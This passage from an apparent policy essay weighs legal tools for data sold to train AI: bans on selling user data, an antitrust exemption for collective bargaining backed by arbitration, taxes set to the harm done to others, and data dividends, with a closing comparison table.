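EPIC's *Companies are selling worker data to train AI* quotes another argument, from the privacy group's brief in the Spirit case, that employers who can sell workers' data will have a reason to collect as much as possible and keep it indefinitely. This seems right. Spirit's 100 million emails were a by-product of running an airline, but a company that expects to sell its archive may start recording meetings for that purpose.

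The main objection is that a ban also stops sales that staff would welcome. Workers at a bankrupt company might prefer a share of $10 million to keeping their old schedules private. A milder law could allow a sale if the staff's elected representatives approved it, but most American workplaces have none. The bill may also be hard to pass. Kaste (2026) reports in *Washington state pioneered a privacy model for the nation* that more than 20 states have passed privacy laws modelled on a 2019 proposal from Washington, yet Washington has not passed its own. Williams Kastner (2026) reports that an earlier Washington bill on electronic monitoring at work failed to pass the state's House of Representatives in 2025 and came back the next year.

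Fallah and colleagues work out when a ban on selling data helps users of online services. In their model, some platforms have low costs and can cover them with income from the service alone, as a large retailer might. Others have high costs and need income from data to stay open. If every platform has low costs, a ban is the best rule for users, because all the services stay open and no one outside the platforms learns anything about users.

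A ban on selling user data can close platforms with high costs. For example, a bus timetable app might cost $3 a year per user to run and earn only $2 from its service. It could make up the missing dollar by selling data on its users' movements, so a ban would shut it down. If the law instead required it to blur the data first, perhaps by giving the district instead of the street, it might still earn the dollar, and its users would lose less privacy than they would without the rule. Fallah and colleagues find that users in a market with both high-cost and low-cost platforms prefer a minimum amount of blurring to a ban. Users do better still if the law bans sales by low-cost platforms and requires only blurring from the rest.

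That result supports a stricter rule for large platforms, which is also how the Digital Markets Act works. But a regulator would have to know which companies could survive without selling data, and every company would have a reason to claim that it couldn't. The model also treats the user as one typical person, so it can't show what happens when some people mind a sale much more than others, which is when one person's sale does the most harm to others.

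### Permission to bargain together

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing on prices. Employees' unions are exempt, but independent sellers aren't, however small. In 1983, lawyers in Washington, DC, whom the city paid to defend poor people, refused new cases until the city raised their fees, which were $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. The city gave in within weeks. The FTC brought a case, and in 1990 the Supreme Court held that the lawyers had illegally fixed prices, even though there were many of them and the city was their only buyer.

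Freelance photographers who agreed to refuse any AI licence below $5 a picture would run the same risk. The risk is less clear for users of a free service, because they could describe themselves as consumers asking for better terms. But few people would found a data union if they had to win a lawsuit first. The European Commission has been more accommodating to individuals, and its 2022 guidelines in many cases let self-employed people who work alone bargain together over their working conditions. However, the guidelines are about work, and generating a search history doesn't obviously count as work.

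American farmers also had trouble bargaining together, because courts could treat a cooperative as a conspiracy among competing farms. In 1922 Congress passed the Capper-Volstead Act, which lets farmers process and sell their produce through an association and agree on the price. The association must either give each member one vote or limit its dividends to 8 percent a year, and it must do at least half of its business with members. If it raises prices unduly, the Secretary of Agriculture can order it to stop.

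RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) proposes a similar exemption for AI training data. Qualifying groups of rights holders could form a joint body to bargain with large AI developers, and an arbitrator would set binding terms if the talks failed. Congress would not have to fix a price or decide whether training on copyrighted work is fair use. RadicalxChange, a foundation that campaigns for collective bargaining over data, notes that the Trump administration also urges Congress, in its National AI Legislative Framework, to let rights holders negotiate together.

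RadicalxChange argues that developers won't pay voluntarily because none can afford to while its competitors train on the same material for free. It cites a memo, circulated among Anthropic's leaders in 2021 and made public in the book authors' lawsuit, that proposed giving the people who produce training data a share of the profits from the models they help train. RadicalxChange says no AI company has since built such a scheme. The argument is too strong as a general claim, since developers do pay News Corp and Reddit. It better explains why they pay only sellers who can threaten them with a lawsuit or withhold something new.

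Arbitration would matter more than the exemption itself. An exemption lets sellers ask for a price together, but without arbitration, a developer that already has their work can ignore them. The arbitrator would need a way to value the data. RadicalxChange points to work by Glen Weyl and Raul Castro Fernandez, who suggest using two things that developers already measure. How much a model improves with more data would set the total payment, and the mixture of sources used in training would determine how to divide it between groups. The method would be accurate enough to set separate shares for newspapers and photographers, but not for each photographer.

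Compulsory bargaining can get sellers paid, but a buyer that can do without the goods can escape it. Australia passed a law in 2021 that let the government send Google and Facebook to arbitration if they didn't reach deals with news publishers. Both companies then signed deals, by most estimates worth about A$200 million a year in total, without the government using that power. Canada passed a similar law in 2023. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, but Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada and paid nothing. In 2024 Meta also said it would not renew its Australian deals. Under this kind of law, an AI developer would probably pay for medical textbooks and drop most everyday blogs.

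The exemption would also miss many data sellers because it is for people who hold rights, such as authors and musicians. Reddit's users have already licensed their posts to the company, so a developer could go on buying from Reddit. Someone whose phone produces a location history has no copyright to license.

A group that is allowed to bargain for its members can also exploit buyers by restricting supply. Between 2003 and 2010, a programme run by American dairy cooperatives paid farmers to send more than 500,000 cows to slaughter, which reduced the supply of milk. Buyers sued, saying this had raised prices, and the cooperatives settled for $52 million in 2016. Restricting the supply of data would be even more wasteful, because another copy costs almost nothing to make. If a union priced medical records so high that only two companies could afford them, other researchers couldn't use records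 that already exist.

Several unions could do more damage than one. Suppose a developer would pay $100 million for a collection that needs photographs, captions and expert labels, each owned by a different union. If each union demands $40 million, the total is $120 million and there is no sale, although every union would have been better off accepting $30 million. A single negotiator for all three would see that the total was too high. When the unions sell similar data, competition between them holds the price down instead.

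These are good reasons to put conditions on an exemption, as Congress did with farmers, but weaker reasons to refuse one, because the law already allows the buyers to be very large. But an exemption would not protect people outside the group, whom a union's sales can still harm.

### Taxing the harm

Economists' usual answer to an externality is a tax equal to the harm done to others. Such a tax stops a data sale only when the sale does more harm than good. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, when the first sister has a *v* of 0.5 and the second a *v* of 3, the first sister's sale harms the second by about 1.22. With a tax of that amount, the platform would have to spend 1.47, including the 0.25 it pays the first sister, on a record worth about 0.90 to it, so it doesn't buy. If the second sister's *v* were only 1.2, the tax would be 0.49 and the record would still be worth buying.

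But to set the tax correctly, the government would need to know how closely each seller resembles everyone else and how much everyone else values their privacy. A company may know how similar people are, but nobody knows how much they value their privacy, and Lin's experiment found that people's characteristics reveal little about how much they mind sharing. The right tax would also change with every sale, because the harm depends on what the platform already knows.

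A flat tax is simpler but would also stop harmless sales. It would have to exceed about 0.65 to prevent the first sister's sale in the harmful case. Someone with the same *v* who resembles nobody else would also sell for 0.25, and the platform would gain 0.5 from their record. That sale harms no one, but any tax above 0.25 would stop it. A sensible compromise would be to set higher rates for types of data that reveal a lot about other people, such as genetic data or address books. The tax would also have to apply to data that companies collect for free, or they would stop paying for data.

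Galperti and colleagues propose a tax for the different externality in their model, where one person's presence helps another get a lower price. In the version of the marketplace where staying away is worth 60 cents to everyone, the ten $1 buyers won't join for the 50 cents on offer. If the government charges each $2 buyer 40 cents for selling their data and gives the money to the $1 buyers, a $1 buyer gets 90 cents and joins. A $2 buyer saves a dollar, pays the 40-cent tax and is left with 60 cents, exactly what staying away is worth, so ten of them may as well join. The $4 they pay in tax covers the payments to the ten $1 buyers.

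A tax like this depends only on the type of record, so the government needn't know who the seller is or how the platform will use the data. But it must know what each type of buyer would pay and get proof of type before it pays the subsidy, so the tax office would have to collect a lot of personal data. Galperti and colleagues show that separate prices for separate uses of the same record would also correct the market. This resembles GDPR's rule that a company must state its purpose when it collects data, but it would require a separate market for every combination of record and use.

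Real proposals are much cruder. A bill introduced in New York State in 2021 would have charged the largest collectors of data up to 50 cents a month for each resident whose data they held. The charge would have been easy to administer, since officials would only have had to count people. But a company would have paid the same for a resident's email address as for ten years of their movements, so the charge would have given it no reason to collect less about anyone.

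### Paying everyone a dividend

A tax on harm is meant to change what companies do, and it works regardless of how the government uses the revenue. A data dividend instead aims to give people a share of the income from their data, and it may leave data collection unchanged. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed one in 2019, but no law followed.

Advertisers in the United States and Canada paid Meta about $200 per resident in 2025. A 5 percent levy on that revenue would give each resident about $10 a year, several times more than most data unions could hope to win, and no one would have to recruit members. A government could distribute the money through the tax system, which would keep handling costs low. Equal payments would not reflect differences in the value of people's data, but they would reach people who never opened an account and whose data is still held by companies.

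Some of the money for a dividend would come from people other than the companies taxed to fund it. When Britain introduced a 2 percent tax on digital services, Google added 2 percent to the bills of advertisers there, and advertisers may pass such charges on to their customers. A dividend can also make the public less willing to restrict the companies that fund it. Participants in a RadicalxChange discussion had the same worry about public ownership of AI.

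Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a far larger scheme, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. As RadicalxChange describes it, OpenAI, Anthropic and other large developers would pay a one-time tax in shares, putting half of their equity into a public fund that would pay every American a dividend. RadicalxChange prefers a fund to handing out the shares. In Russia in the 1990s, ordinary citizens received shares in state companies, and well-connected buyers quickly acquired them. A fund avoids that, but citizens then depend on its managers, as members of a data union depend on theirs. The fund would also belong to one country, although people all over the world wrote the text that the models were trained on.

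A dividend for all citizens would pay the same amount to a photographer whose pictures trained a model and a neighbour who never went online, so it needs a different justification from a payment for data. It may be a fair way to share the gains from AI, but it gives neither person any say over what companies collect.

The table compares how far each tool deals with the three problems of data sellers.

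| Tool | Low price | Lack of coordination | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual rights (GDPR, CCPA) | No, and companies may pass on the cost | No | No |
| One request or signal to many companies (DROP, Global Privacy Control) | No | Partly, for refusal only | Only if very many people use it |
| Registered intermediaries and cooperatives (EU) | Possibly, if buyers agree to negotiate | Partly, since members can't be bound | No |
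| Bans and minimum limits | No | Yes, the law sets terms for everyone | Yes, for the data and uses covered |
| Antitrust exemption | Yes, for sellers with something scarce | Yes, if arbitration backs it | No, and it could make harmful sales easier |
| Tax on data sales | Not by itself | Partly, it replaces an agreement among users | Yes, if the rate is close to the harm |
| Data dividend | Partly, through a payment unrelated to each person's data | No, though nobody needs to organise | No |
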